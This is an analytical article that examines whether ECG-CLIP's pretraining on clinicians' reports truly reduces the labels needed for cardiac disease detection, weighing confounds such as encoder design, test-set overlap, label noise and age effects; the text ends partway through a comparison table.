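The pretrained model's AUCs with 0.5% of the data are very good. The network trained from scratch barely learned anything, and its predictions for the combined category were no better than chance. But roughly 1,000 ECGs should be enough for a supervised model to learn something about these conditions. Al-Masud and colleagues' fitted curve puts S4's AUC at about 0.75 with that many ECGs, also using labels from heart ultrasounds. S4 used all twelve leads and data from different patients, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a better supervised baseline would probably have narrowed the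 gap at Yale considerably.

The Yale result shows a saving of less than 99.5%, because with 0.5% of the data the pretrained model did not match the other network's final AUC for any of the three conditions. Interpolating between the results at 0.5% and 100% of the data gives savings of about 74% for weak pumping, 65% for poor filling and 98% for the combined category. Two points per curve are too few for an accurate estimate, and the true savings are probably higher, for the same reason as with CardioLoom. The estimates vary widely mostly because the curves are again flat, so small differences in AUC change the estimated saving a lot. With all the data, the pretrained model's lead in AUC was 0.006 for poor filling and 0.018 for the combined category.

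### What the percentage leaves out

Label budgets usually count only the training examples, not the labeled ECGs in the validation set, which can far outnumber them. Yu and colleagues reduced the number of training patients to 10% and 1%, but they don't describe reducing the validation set. It had 107,973 ECGs, about twice as many as the 10% training subset and 20 times as many as the 1% subset. If the validation ECGs counted toward the budget, going from 100% to 10% of the training patients would save 74% of the labels instead of 90%. Al-Masud and colleagues reduced the validation set along with the training set, which is closer to what a hospital with few labels would face.

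Researchers can also end up using labels they are supposed not to have when they choose a small subset. Yu and colleagues first selected patients to cover as many of the 45 diagnoses as possible, then filled the remaining places at random. This is sensible for an experiment, because a purely random 1% might contain no examples of a rare diagnosis, and the comparison was fair because all the models received the same patients. But a hospital starting without labels couldn't select patients this way, and a random sample of the same size might work less well.

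The percentage also leaves out the time spent on the text used in pretraining. Clinicians had already checked the reports on ECG-CLIP's 1,679,884 recordings before anyone built a detector. At one minute per report, the checking would have taken about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work for one person. Suppose that confirming a positive label takes half an hour of going through a patient's records, and that ECG-CLIP needs 910 fewer positives per disease. It would then save 455 hours per disease, and would have to be used for about 62 diseases to make up for the time spent on the reports.

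Scripps already had the reports. Their cost matters more for a health system that wants to train its own version but has no archive of reports, perhaps because its ECGs are on paper or its staff rarely correct the machine's reading. That system would have to get the reports first or adapt a model that another institution has trained.

With Wearable-Echo-FM, the pretraining text is much closer to the labels. An ultrasound report normally describes how well the heart pumps and whether its valves leak, which is what the detectors were later trained to find. The model had therefore been trained on written versions of the answers for many of its 194,551 pretraining ECGs before the team limited it to about 1,000 labels. A hospital could have turned many of those reports into yes-or-no labels with a simple search or a language model, then trained an ordinary supervised network on them. In the Yale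 comparison, the network trained from scratch didn't get these extra labels.

The reports ECG-CLIP learned from probably helped it less with amyloidosis and with predicting future disease, since they seldom cover either. But overread reports often name an infarction or describe a shifted ST segment, so some of the heart attack labels that ECG-CLIP "saved" may already have been in its pretraining data, in the cardiologists' own words.

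## Finding out whether the reports cause the saving

ECG-CLIP learned from clinicians' reports and the signal-only models did not, but the models may also differ in how many ECGs they learned from, which hospitals those ECGs came from and how their encoders are built. Any of these differences could reduce the number of labels a detector needs, so ECG-CLIP's lead may not be due to the reports. The gaps between the models mostly closed as labels were added, but any better starting point would produce that pattern, so it doesn't show that the reports caused the lead.

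### What the comparators can show

The Scripps team compared ECG-CLIP with six other models:

| Comparator | Pretraining | What could explain ECG-CLIP's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | None | Pretraining, or a more flexible model |
| Standard deep learning model | None | Pretraining, or a better network design |
| OpenAI's CLIP | Internet images with captions | Learning from ECGs instead of photographs |
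| Three signal-only models, including DeepECG-SSL | ECGs without text | Reports, number and source of ECGs, network design or training method |

CLIP, like ECG-CLIP, was trained by matching inputs with text. It takes images, so the team presumably had to draw each ECG as a picture. A lead over CLIP suggests that general training on pictures and text isn't enough for reading ECGs, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the reports and how much from the recordings.

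The signal-only models are the only ones that help show whether the reports cause the saving, and DeepECG-SSL's details are the easiest to compare. *PACE-ECG* (Cavarra, Lovatelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepECG-SSL was pretrained on more than 1.4 million ECGs, so ECG-CLIP had at most about 20% more. That difference is unlikely to explain ECG-CLIP's lead over DeepECG-SSL.

Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026), in *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, measured how much adding recordings helps. They pretrained models without text on 18,000 to 11 million ECGs. For their two best training methods, the pretraining loss fell in proportion to the number of ECGs raised to the power −0.189 or −0.062. Under a plain power law, 20% more ECGs would lower the loss by only 3% or 1%. A lower loss generally went with better detectors, but a change that small would probably improve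 them very little.

The choice of hospital may not matter much either. Al-Masud and Strodthoff got largely similar results from 753,000 ECGs in a Harvard collection and 759,000 in MIMIC-IV-ECG. Khattak and colleagues found somewhat larger differences between sources in different countries, but the differences were still modest when they trained and tested the add-on network on the same dataset.

Network design is harder to rule out. Al-Masud and Strodthoff combined three encoder designs with five signal-only training methods. S4, which updates a running summary as it processes the recording, beat a Transformer and a convolutional network on most tasks with every training method. They concluded that the design mattered more than the training method. Their S4 encoder had only about 3 million adjustable values, compared with 87 million in ECG-JEPA. If ECG-CLIP has a better encoder than its rivals,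 it could need fewer labels even without the reports.

### When a comparator has already seen the test ECGs

The Scripps team tested its disease detectors on MIMIC-IV, which Yu and colleagues list among DeepECG-SSL's pretraining sources. DeepECG-SSL had already trained on recordings from the same patients and machines, so its embeddings may represent these recordings better than recordings from a new hospital. It could not have memorized the diagnoses, because its pretraining used no labels. ECG-CLIP had trained only on Scripps recordings.

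This overlap most likely helps DeepECG-SSL and understates ECG-CLIP's lead. ECG-FM improved after extra pretraining on Columbia's ECGs, and Al-Masud and Strodthoff similarly found that extra pretraining on the target dataset helped on nearly all tasks. They use this effect to explain why ECG-JEPA did so well on datasets from its own pretraining data.

Even a small advantage could change the estimated saving. Suppose ECG-CLIP's AUC is 0.02 higher than DeepECG-SSL's when both use all the labels, and rises by 0.02 with each tenfold increase in labels. The formula from the previous section gives a saving of 90%. If earlier exposure to MIMIC-IV raised DeepECG-SSL's AUC by 0.01, the lead without that advantage would be 0.03 and the saving 97%. The advantage would affect the 91% figure only if DeepECG-SSL was the next-best model for at least one of the diseases.

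To avoid the problem, *BenchECG and xECG* (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025) sets a rule that models should not be pretrained on any of its benchmark's test datasets. The rule would exclude DeepECG-SSL, which was pretrained on one of those datasets, MIMIC-IV-ECG.

One model's lead over another on MIMIC-IV can also differ a lot from its lead on other datasets. Cavarra and colleagues compared how well DeepECG-SSL and their own model, PACE-ECG, predicted heart failure after a heart attack. PACE-ECG's lead in AUC was 0.028 on MIMIC-IV, 0.073 on another Boston collection and 0.078 on one from Atlanta. Both models were pretrained on MIMIC-IV, so DeepECG-SSL's pretraining on it can't fully explain why the lead was smaller there.

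### An experiment that would isolate the reports

The Scripps team could test what the reports add by pretraining one encoder with masked reconstruction, then training two copies of it further on the same ECGs for the same number of updates. One copy would learn to match ECGs with their reports, while the other would learn a task that needs no text, such as matching two altered versions of each recording. The team would then build detectors from both copies using the same labeled patients and compare their learning curves.

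The copies would share the same network design and train on the same number of ECGs from the same hospital, so a consistent difference would have to come from the second training task. The copy trained without text is important because extra training can help by itself. The team would also need to repeat the experiment with different random settings and different samples of labeled patients.

A third copy of the model could learn from yes-or-no findings extracted from the reports, such as "atrial fibrillation: yes". If it did as well as the copy trained on full reports, hospitals could get the same benefit from a list of diagnoses, without a text encoder.

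The team trained ECG-CLIP with masked reconstruction before training it on reports, so they should already have had a version trained without reports. The press release gives no comparison between that version and the finished model.

Cavarra and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a different part of the training. They trained two versions of PACE-ECG with the same encoder, ECGs and additional tasks. One learned to match two altered copies of the same ECG, while the other learned to match two ECGs recorded from the same patient within 60 days of each other. Matching different recordings raised the AUC for heart failure from 0.712 to 0.779 in Boston and from 0.720 to 0.787 in Atlanta. It also raised the AUC for predicting death by 0.05 to 0.06 at both sites.

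Neither version matched ECGs with text, and both used the same few rhythm labels derived from reports. A better signal-only training task can therefore improve a model substantially. Without a control like this one, researchers could easily credit a similar improvement to reports.

### Adding reports to a signal-only model

The CardioLoom study comes closest to the experiment needed for ECG-CLIP. Yu and colleagues built CardioLoom by starting with DeepECG-SSL's weights and training further on the Zhongshan ECGs and reports, so the two models have the same encoder design. They then adapted both models with the same labels for 45 routine ECG diagnoses. The scores below are average AUPRCs. The results from other sources cover 203 diagnosis-dataset pairs.

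| Share of training patients | CardioLoom, Zhongshan | DeepECG-SSL, Zhongshan | CardioLoom, elsewhere | DeepECG-SSL, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.420 | 0.374 | 0.330 | 0.314 |
| 10% | 0.559 | 0.527 | 0.401 | 0.394 |
| 100% | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.425 | 0.424 |

CardioLoom's lead at Zhongshan was 0.046 with 1% of the patients and 0.009 with all of them. Elsewhere, it was 0.016 and 0.001.

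By interpolation on a log scale, CardioLoom would need about 5.9% of the patients to match the Zhongshan score that DeepECG-SSL gets with 10%, a saving of 41%. At the full budget, the saving is about 27%. On data from elsewhere, the savings fall to about 20% and 9%. These are rough estimates from three points per curve, and they use AUPRC instead of AUC. They are still far below 91%, even though routine ECG diagnoses are what reports usually mention.

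Part of CardioLoom's advantage over DeepECG-SSL at Zhongshan may not come from the reports. CardioLoom's extra training also included 2.8 million recordings from Zhongshan, which supplied the internal test. The test patients were not in that training data, but the ECG machines, signal filters and mix of diseases were probably much the same. DeepECG-SSL was not trained on any Zhongshan ECGs until the team adapted it with labeled ones, and the 1% subset contained only 5,218.

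The smaller lead at other hospitals fits this explanation, but it could have other causes. The detectors learned Zhongshan's definitions of the diagnoses, and other hospitals' labels don't match them perfectly. This mismatch could lower both models' scores and narrow the gap. Yu and colleagues also kept the encoder's early convolutional layers frozen, which limited how far CardioLoom could adapt to Zhongshan's equipment.

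The results from outside Zhongshan don't show whether the reports cause the saving either. CardioLoom was trained on about three times as many ECGs as DeepECG-SSL, counting those used to train the model it started from. One of the outside hospitals, in Xiamen, is also affiliated with Zhongshan and uses the same diagnostic terms. To isolate the effect of the reports, the team would need to train DeepECG-SSL further on the same Zhongshan ECGs without their reports.

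The published confidence intervals show how the scores might change with different test patients, but not with different training patients.

Yu and colleagues ran one controlled test of how a model uses reports. They trained an ordinary CLIP-style model on the same Zhongshan data, with the same encoder and training schedule, but without CardioLoom's treatment of repeated reports. CardioLoom's AUPRC was higher by 0.010 with 1% of the patients, 0.013 with 10%, and 0.003 with all of them, though the last difference could easily be due to chance.

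The ordinary version must therefore have scored about 0.546 with 10% of the patients, which is 0.019 above DeepECG-SSL. About 40% of CardioLoom's lead over DeepECG-SSL with that many patients depended on how the program handled repeated reports. The other 60% came from the rest of the extra training, which included both the reports and the additional ECGs.

This test keeps the hospital and the recordings constant, so it is better evidence that using the reports matters. But CardioLoom's sampling rule also selects ECGs with unusual reports more often. The extra training on unusual ECGs might have helped even if the model had not been trained on the text.

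### Saving labels without reports

Signal-only pretraining produced most of the improvement at Zhongshan. With 1% of the patients, CardioLoom scored 0.214 higher than the supervised control, which scored 0.206. DeepECG-SSL's signal-only pretraining accounts for 0.168 of that gain, or 79%. With 10% of the patients, the share is 83%. ECG-FM, another signal-only model, scored 0.367 with 1% of the patients and 0.515 with 10%, so the result doesn't depend on DeepECG-SSL being unusually good.

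These shares may exaggerate the role of signal-only pretraining, because the control may have been undertrained. They also depend on the order of training. If CardioLoom had learned from reports first, report matching might have produced much of the same gain, leaving less for signal-only training to add.

*Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026), the journal article on DeepECG-SSL, gives more evidence of what a model can learn without matching ECGs to text. It compares DeepECG-SSL with DeepECG-SL, a supervised model. A program extracted DeepECG-SL's labels for 77 heart conditions from ECG reports. Two of the tasks below involve long QT syndrome, a disorder in which the ventricles take too long to recharge.

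| Task | ECGs | DeepECG-SSL's AUC | DeepECG-SL's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the genetic type of long QT syndrome | 127 | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| Detecting long QT syndrome | 934 | 0.767 | 0.735 |
| Detecting a weakly pumping heart | 25,252 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| Predicting atrial fibrillation within 5 years | 132,050 | 0.742 | 0.734 |

DeepECG-SSL's lead was largest on the smallest dataset, which is consistent with pretraining reducing the need for labels. DeepECG-SL had learned from the reports' diagnoses, so information from reports did not guarantee a better starting point for a new task. However, the four tasks differ in more than size, and an AUC based on 127 ECGs is imprecise. The difference on the second task was not statistically significant.

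*ECG-FM* (2025) describes a model pretrained on 1.5 million ECGs without text, using masked reconstruction and contrastive learning. After fine-tuning, it outperformed task-specific baselines when labeled datasets were small or medium-sized. Its developers tested it on MIMIC-IV-ECG, and Yu and colleagues list MIMIC-IV among its pretraining sources, so exposure to the recordings during pretraining may have helped here too.

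Signal-only models also differ in how many labels they need. Al-Masud and Strodthoff trained five with the same encoder design on up to 11 million ECGs, then plotted their error in detecting structural heart disease against the number of labels. Contrastive predictive coding had the lowest error at every number of labels. It gives a model part of a recording and trains it to distinguish what comes next from other stretches of the same recording. Data2vec had the highest error throughout. It trains a model to predict the internal values that a slowly changing copy of the model produces for stretches hidden from the original.

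The differences mattered most when labels were scarce. The ranking also changed with the number of labels. A method called DinoSR did poorly with few labels but eventually overtook JEPA, the method behind ECG-JEPA. ECG-CLIP could therefore need far fewer labels than one signal-only model and only slightly fewer than another. Beating three signal-only models is better evidence that the reports cause the saving than beating one, but a signal-only model with a stronger training method might still match ECG-CLIP.

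Al-Masud and Strodthoff left text out of their study but suggest that it could be useful at a later stage of training. CardioLoom's results are consistent with that. A team without reports could still get much of the saving in labeled examples from a good signal-only model, then add reports if they become available.

### How much depends on the rest of the recipe

Models that learn from the same reports can also need very different numbers of labels. Lewis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen encoders of several models, including their own MS-ECG-FM. They also tested an untrained encoder with random weights. The table gives AUCs for PTB-XL's broad diagnostic categories and for structural heart disease confirmed by ultrasound.

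| Encoder | Text or labels used in pretraining | PTB-XL, 1% of labels | Structural disease, 1% | Structural disease, 10% | Structural disease, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 0.820 | 0.671 | 0.713 | 0.761 |
| MERL | Machine ECG reports | 0.863 | 0.655 | 0.742 | 0.783 |
| D-BETA | Machine ECG reports | 0.860 | 0.699 | 0.746 | 0.766 |
| MELP | Machine ECG reports | 0.864 | 0.696 | 0.761 | 0.784 |
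| ECGFounder | Labels from diagnostic statements | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.772 | 0.792 |
| MS-ECG-FM | ECG reports and other hospital notes | 0.895 | 0.749 | 0.817 | 0.834 |

The untrained encoder did fairly well because even random calculations preserve some information about the signal, which a linear classifier can use. For structural disease with 1% of the labels, it scored higher than MERL and only slightly lower than the other two models trained on machine reports. ECG reports rarely describe valves or pumping strength, so learning to match ECGs to reports may have helped the models little with this task. But the untrained encoder had the same network design as MS-ECG-FM, so part of its advantage over MERL may come from the design.

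MS-ECG-FM did better with 10% of the labels than any other model did with all of them. Its label saving compared with ECGFounder trained on all the labels was about 96%, larger than ECG-CLIP's. The additional hospital notes may not be the reason for this larger saving.

As a control, Lewis and colleagues trained a version of MS-ECG-FM with the same design but only machine ECG reports. With all the labels, its AUC for structural disease was 0.815, compared with 0.784 for MELP, which had learned from the same kind of text. The full MS-ECG-FM reached 0.834. This suggests that 0.031 of its 0.050 lead over MELP came from the design and training method, and only 0.019 from the additional notes and cardiologists' reports.

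Differences in design could also explain some of ECG-CLIP's lead over the signal-only models. Many programs rescale each ECG before training, which removes information about how tall the waves are. Lewis and colleagues kept the original voltages because some diagnoses, such as a thickened left ventricle, depend on them. They also used embeddings from an existing clinical language model and a different signal encoder.

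### Whether the saving follows what reports mention

If reports reduce the number of labels needed mainly by naming diseases, they should help more with heart attacks than with amyloidosis. Lewis and colleagues ran tests on the same three diseases as ECG-CLIP, using diagnosis codes from MIMIC-IV and all the available training labels. The table compares the untrained encoder with versions trained on one kind of ECG report.

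| Disease | Positive test ECGs | Untrained | Machine reports | Cardiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a raised ST segment | 118 | 0.812 | 0.902 | 0.920 |
| Heart attack without a raised ST segment | 396 | 0.726 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 35 | 0.754 | 0.790 | 0.768 |
| Cardiac amyloidosis | 6 | 0.873 | 0.829 | 0.893 |

Training on reports raised the AUC for heart attacks by about 0.10. For the two rarer diseases, the untrained encoder was not significantly worse than the best model, although there were too few positive cases to rule out a benefit. The comparison also can't show how well a signal-only model would have done.

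CardioLoom's results for amyloidosis are mixed. Its AUPRC was 0.095, slightly below DeepECG-SSL's 0.108. But when Yu and colleagues set both detectors to flag about 1% of ECGs without the disease, CardioLoom found 57 of the 115 positive ECGs, while DeepECG-SSL found 34. Those 115 ECGs came from only 11 patients, so one or two patients with many recordings could account for much of the difference.

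ECG-CLIP's savings don't follow the expected pattern. It needed close to 90% fewer labeled examples for all three diseases and for future atrial fibrillation, even though a report on a normal rhythm can't include that diagnosis.

The reports may still have helped indirectly. Reports that never mention amyloidosis may often note low voltage, a possible sign of it, and a report on a normal rhythm may mention an enlarged atrium, which makes atrial fibrillation more likely. Learning to recognize these signs could make the embeddings useful for many diseases. But a better encoder or a better signal-only training task could produce similar savings across diseases.

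## Testing the model on another hospital's patients and on single-lead recordings

The Scripps team tested ECG-CLIP's disease detectors on 800,035 ECGs from 161,352 patients in MIMIC-IV, the public database from a Boston hospital. ECG-CLIP's signal encoder had learned only from Scripps recordings, but the team used cross-validation, which meant training the final classifier on labels from the Boston data too.

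The test therefore shows whether ECG-CLIP's embeddings are useful at a new hospital that has its own labels, but not how well a detector trained on Scripps labels would work in Boston without further training.

### What a new classifier can hide

Suppose a detector from one hospital scores patients with a disease two standard deviations higher, on average, than everyone else, which gives it an AUC of 0.92. A second hospital records half of its patients on one kind of ECG machine and half on another, and one kind raises the detector's scores by two standard deviations. Among patients recorded on the same kind of machine, the AUC is still 0.92. But a typical healthy patient on one kind scores as high as a typical sick patient on the other, so the overall AUC drops to 0.84. A classifier trained on the second hospital's labels could learn to correct for the machines, so cross-validation there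 might not reveal the problem.

Larger failures are possible. A classifier that Khattak and colleagues trained only on Boston labels did little better than guessing in Shanghai.

Finished detectors can also stay accurate on data from elsewhere. *Foundation models for generalizable electrocardiogram interpretation* reports that the AUCs of DeepECG-SSL and DeepECG-SL fell by only 0.02 to 0.05 on ten outside datasets totaling 821,403 ECGs. Most of the 77 diagnoses tested are ones that cardiologists read directly from the trace, such as rhythm disorders, and these mean much the same at every hospital. Amyloidosis may be harder, because hospitals differ in how actively they look for it.

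### The scores

The table lists the AUCs that the Scripps team reports. The last column estimates the share of cases a detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 5% of patients without the condition. This estimate is rough because it is based on the assumption that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| What the model has to tell from the ECG | AUC | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|
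| Whether the patient has an acute myocardial infarction | 0.963 | 81% |
| Whether the patient has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 0.861 | 46% |
| Whether the patient has cardiac amyloidosis | 0.852 | 43% |
| Whether a patient with a normal rhythm will develop atrial fibrillation | 0.867 | 47% |
| Whether the patient will die within 30 days of an emergency visit | 0.855 | 44% |
| Whether the patient will die within 30 days of surgery | 0.797 | 32% |
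| Whether the patient will develop chronic kidney disease within three years | 0.802 | 33% |
| Whether the patient will develop type 2 diabetes within three years | 0.729 | 22% |

According to HMP Global Learning Network, ECG-CLIP outperformed every other model at predicting atrial fibrillation and the later outcomes. The press release gives no AUCs for the other models, and a first-place model can be only slightly better than the rest. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer* (Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven published ECG models on 24 sets of yes-or-no labels. On half of these sets, the best and third-best models differed by no more than 0.011 in AUC. On three of the six sets from MIMIC-IV, at least two models were statistically tied for first place.

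The press release also gives no confidence intervals, which matter most for the rare diseases. If the amyloidosis AUC of 0.852 came from 60 positive ECGs, each from a different patient, its standard error would be about 0.03, and the true AUC could plausibly be from 0.79 to 0.91. With 1,000 such ECGs, the range would be about 0.84 to 0.87. Lewis and colleagues had only six positive ECGs for amyloidosis in their MIMIC-IV test set, so 60 may be closer than 1,000 to what the database can provide. The difference between 0.852 for amyloidosis and 0.861 for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy could easily be due to chance.

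An overall AUC also depends on which patients without amyloidosis are in the test set. Suppose 5% of them have thick heart muscle for another reason. These are the patients a doctor would most want help distinguishing from those with amyloidosis. If the detector's AUC is only 0.60 against this group but 0.865 against the other 95%, its overall AUC is still 0.852.

ECG-CLIP's score for heart attacks is surprisingly high. In Lewis and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-IV, a model trained on cardiologists' reports had an AUC of 0.920 for heart attacks with a raised ST segment and 0.823 for those without one. ECG-CLIP may be better, but the definition of a heart attack could also explain part of the difference. Cavarra and colleagues used the general diagnosis codes for acute myocardial infarction, which include both types. The task would be easier if most cases had a raised ST segment.

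### When nobody has checked the labels

Cardiologists did not review the MIMIC-IV labels. *Prospects for AI-Enhanced ECG as a Unified Screening Tool* (2023) describes a common labeling method that links each ECG to the diagnosis codes from the patient's hospital discharge or, if there are none, from the emergency department.

Like a discharge summary, a discharge code applies to the whole hospital stay, so an ECG recorded days before a heart attack can count as positive for one. Hospitals also assign codes partly for billing, and a coder may record a diagnosis that doctors suspected but never confirmed.

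If the wrong positives are no different from ordinary negatives, they pull the AUC toward 0.5:

measured AUC = (1 − e) × true AUC + e × 0.5

Here e is the share of positive labels that are wrong. With a true AUC of 0.90 and 20% wrong positives, the measured AUC is 0.82. Missed cases among the negatives have much less effect when a disease is rare, because they are a tiny share of all the negatives.

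*A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* (Hughes, Theurer and colleagues, 2025) found a difference in this direction. The team trained a model on Stanford ECGs to detect 1,243 diagnoses, taking the labels from codes recorded within 30 days of each ECG. For heart failure with weak pumping, the AUC was several percentage points lower than in earlier work on the same group of patients that took its labels from heart ultrasounds. However, the earlier work included only patients who had an ultrasound, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

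Wrong labels lower the AUC less when the mislabeled patients' ECGs resemble those of patients with the disease. Suppose 20% of the patients labeled positive for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy actually have heart muscle thickened by high blood pressure, which can look similar on an ECG. The detector might rank them above ordinary patients 80% of the time. The measured AUC would then be 0.88, close to the true 0.90.

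Heart attacks are a further complication because doctors use the ECG to diagnose them. They look for a rise in troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and for other evidence such as symptoms, ECG changes or an abnormal scan. For a heart attack with a raised ST segment, the ECG finding is part of the diagnosis. Lewis and colleagues therefore put the codes for both types of heart attack in a group of "established ECG diagnoses".

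This can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients have heart attacks, and 80 of them have visible signs on the ECG. The detector finds 72 of those 80 and 6 of the other 20, or 78% overall. If doctors miss half of the heart attacks without visible signs, only 90 patients are labeled as having heart attacks. The detector finds about 75 of these, so its measured detection rate is 83%. Emergency doctors routinely test troponin in patients with chest pain, even if the ECG is normal, so the real effect is probably smaller.

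Detecting a heart attack that already shows on an ECG is easier than detecting a disease that cardiologists usually can't see on one, though it can still be useful, for instance where no cardiologist is available. The labels for amyloidosis and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy depend mainly on imaging and other tests, although a doctor may have ordered those tests because of an abnormal ECG.

### What age and sex could explain

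An ECG contains a lot of information about a patient's sex and age. In *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms*, researchers trained networks on ECGs from a large referral hospital, using one recording from each of 124,415 adults. The networks identified a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.947, estimated age with an average error of 8.4 years, and identified whether a patient was at least 40 years old with an AUC of 0.923.

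Many of the outcomes in the ECG-CLIP study are more common in older people, so a model can predict them fairly well just by estimating age. Suppose patients who die within 30 days of an emergency visit average 78 years old and survivors average 60, with a standard deviation of 17 years in both groups. Ranking patients by their actual age would give an AUC of 0.77. A model that only estimated age from the ECG, with an average error of 8.4 years, would have an AUC of roughly 0.73.

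These ages are made up, but similar effects probably occur in real data. For example, Hughes and colleagues report an AUC of 0.84 for menstrual disorders. The model most likely recognized younger women rather than signs of the disorder in the heart's electrical activity. Sex and age could also help the model identify cardiac amyloidosis, because its most common form mainly affects older men and the comparison group includes patients of all ages.

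A model can reasonably use age, because older patients are at higher risk. But a doctor already knows the patient's age and sex, so a useful test measures how much the ECG adds. Researchers can build a model from age, sex and known illnesses, add the ECG score, and measure the change in AUC on the same patients. They can also compare only patients of the same age and sex, in which case a model that had learned nothing except age and sex would have an AUC of 0.5.

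Hughes and colleagues compared their ECG model with age alone and with a simple model that used age, sex, race, ethnicity and body mass index. The press release on ECG-CLIP mentions no such comparison. ECG-CLIP beat the two supervised baselines, but that doesn't show that it provides any information beyond the patient's age, sex and medical history.

*CARDIAC-FM* describes a model pretrained on ECGs paired with magnetic resonance images of the heart. Combining the model's ECG features with established clinical risk scores, which normally include age and sex, predicted cardiovascular outcomes better than the scores alone. This is some evidence that ECGs can add information beyond age and sex, so ECG-CLIP is more likely to do so too, but the result doesn't show how much ECG-CLIP adds.

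### Signs of general illness

A model can also recognize that a patient is generally unwell. Hughes and colleagues found 37 conditions outside the heart that their model detected well at both Stanford and Cedars-Sinai. When they used the model's score for one condition to detect another, scores for four diseases were enough to detect 35 of the 37 conditions, each nearly as well as the score trained for that condition.

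For example, the model had an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When the team used the model's respiratory failure score instead, the AUC for sepsis was also 0.84. The two conditions can affect the heart in similar ways, and very sick patients often have both. Simple models based on standard ECG measurements could also explain much of ECG-CLIP's performance for sepsis, respiratory failure and neutropenia, a shortage of a type of white blood cell.

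An AUC around 0.8 is not strong evidence that a model has found a sign specific to one disease. In *Prospects for AI-Enhanced ECG as a Unified Screening Tool*, the AUC was above 0.8 for 439 of 1,079 diagnosis codes in emergency patients. ECG-CLIP's score of 0.802 for future kidney disease would not stand out among them.

Recognizing general illness is more reasonable for predicting death, since severe illness causes most deaths. But emergency staff can often see that a patient is severely ill, and they also have blood pressure, oxygen levels and blood tests. ECG-CLIP would be most useful for patients who seem stable but are at high risk, and an AUC over all patients doesn't show how well it identifies them. The lower AUC after surgery may partly reflect a narrower range of patients. Surgeons try not to operate on people who are unlikely to survive, so the patients who die may be harder to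 distinguish from the rest.

### How complete the later outcomes are

Predicting an outcome also requires knowing what happened to the patient after the ECG. The press release mentions the dataset of over 800,000 ECGs only for the three disease-detection tasks, so the outcome tasks may have used other records. In MIMIC-IV, at least, deaths are easier to track than new diagnoses. Coppola and colleagues explain that the database combines hospital deaths with those in the Massachusetts state registry, up to a year after the patient's last discharge. Labels for death within 30 days should therefore be fairly complete, except for patients who died in another state.

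Chronic kidney disease and diabetes are different because a family doctor elsewhere may diagnose them without the hospital ever recording it, and the patient then counts as a "no". Patients who often return to the hospital have more chances to get a diagnosis code, so a model could score well partly by recognizing people who are likely to come back.

Cavarra and colleagues had a related problem when they predicted heart failure after a heart attack. They excluded patients with a previous diagnosis of heart failure and used one ECG per patient, but follow-up varied between patients and hospitals. They therefore describe their AUCs as measuring recorded outcomes during the available follow-up, not the risk over a fixed period. The Scripps tasks have a fixed period of three years, but that doesn't solve the problem if some patients stop appearing in the records before the three years end.

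Some "future" diseases may already have been present at the time of the ECG. Early kidney disease often causes no symptoms, so doctors may diagnose it years after it begins. Hughes and colleagues achieved an AUC of 0.80 in detecting kidney disease that doctors had recorded within 30 days of the ECG. ECG-CLIP scored almost the same for predicting kidney disease over three years. This could be a coincidence, since the patients and models were different, but it would also make sense if ECG-CLIP were partly detecting undiagnosed kidney disease. That could still help patients, but it is different from predicting who will become ill.

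The same problem applies to atrial fibrillation, which often comes and goes, so a patient can have a normal rhythm during the ECG and an episode the next day. ECG-CLIP's AUC of 0.867 is much higher than the 0.742 that DeepECG-SSL achieved for predicting atrial fibrillation within five years. But the tests used different patients, and a large part of the gap could come from how each team chose them. Predicting the next recorded episode in someone who already has the condition is easier than predicting a first episode years ahead. The press release doesn't give the time period for ECG-CLIP's predictions or specify whether the team excluded patients with earlier episodes.

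### Heart attacks from a single lead

The Scripps team also tested whether ECG-CLIP could detect anterior infarction, a heart attack in the front wall of the heart, from a single lead. The AUC was above 0.75 with either lead I or lead II alone. These results come from Scripps data, so they don't show how well single-lead detection works at another hospital.

An AUC of 0.75 is much better than guessing, but far below the 0.963 for heart attacks in general with twelve leads. Under the same assumptions as in the table, a detector with an AUC of 0.75 would catch about 24% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of other patients. The two results also differ in hospital and type of heart attack, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of removing eleven leads.

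Infarctions in the heart's front wall are hard to detect with leads I and II because these leads use only limb electrodes, and the chest electrodes for V1 to V4 are closest to that wall. A large anterior infarction can still shift the ST segment in the limb leads, but a smaller one may barely change them. The earlier Scripps project that reconstructed twelve leads from three used leads I and II plus a chest lead, V3.

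If the team took the labels from the Scripps reports, the task may have been easier because ECG-CLIP had already learned to match the diagnosis with text during pretraining. Labels from angiograms, which are X-rays of the heart's arteries, would have made the test more independent.

### Why a hospital lead is not a watch recording

A smartwatch usually measures the voltage between the wrist it is worn on and a finger of the other hand. This approximates lead I, which is the voltage between the two arms. Recording something like lead II takes an extra step, such as holding the watch against the left leg.

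Even lead I differs between a hospital and a watch. In a hospital, trained staff attach sticky electrodes that make good contact with the skin, and the patient lies still. A watch has small, dry electrodes, and its owner may be standing, moving or pressing too lightly. The watch may also filter out slow voltage changes to remove drift, which can distort the ST segment. This distortion matters little for detecting an irregular rhythm, but it could hide or mimic signs of a heart attack.

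Coppola and colleagues tested how models trained on hospital ECGs perform on recordings from real devices. They fine-tuned seven published models and their own model, RELAY, on twelve-lead ECGs. Then, without further training, they tested the models on one set of recordings from a handheld recorder and another from an adhesive patch. They also tested the models on single leads taken from hospital ECGs. The table gives the AUCs for four of the eight models.

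| Model | Hospital, 12 leads | Hospital, lead I only | Handheld recorder | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 0.892 | 0.747 | 0.808 | 0.704 |
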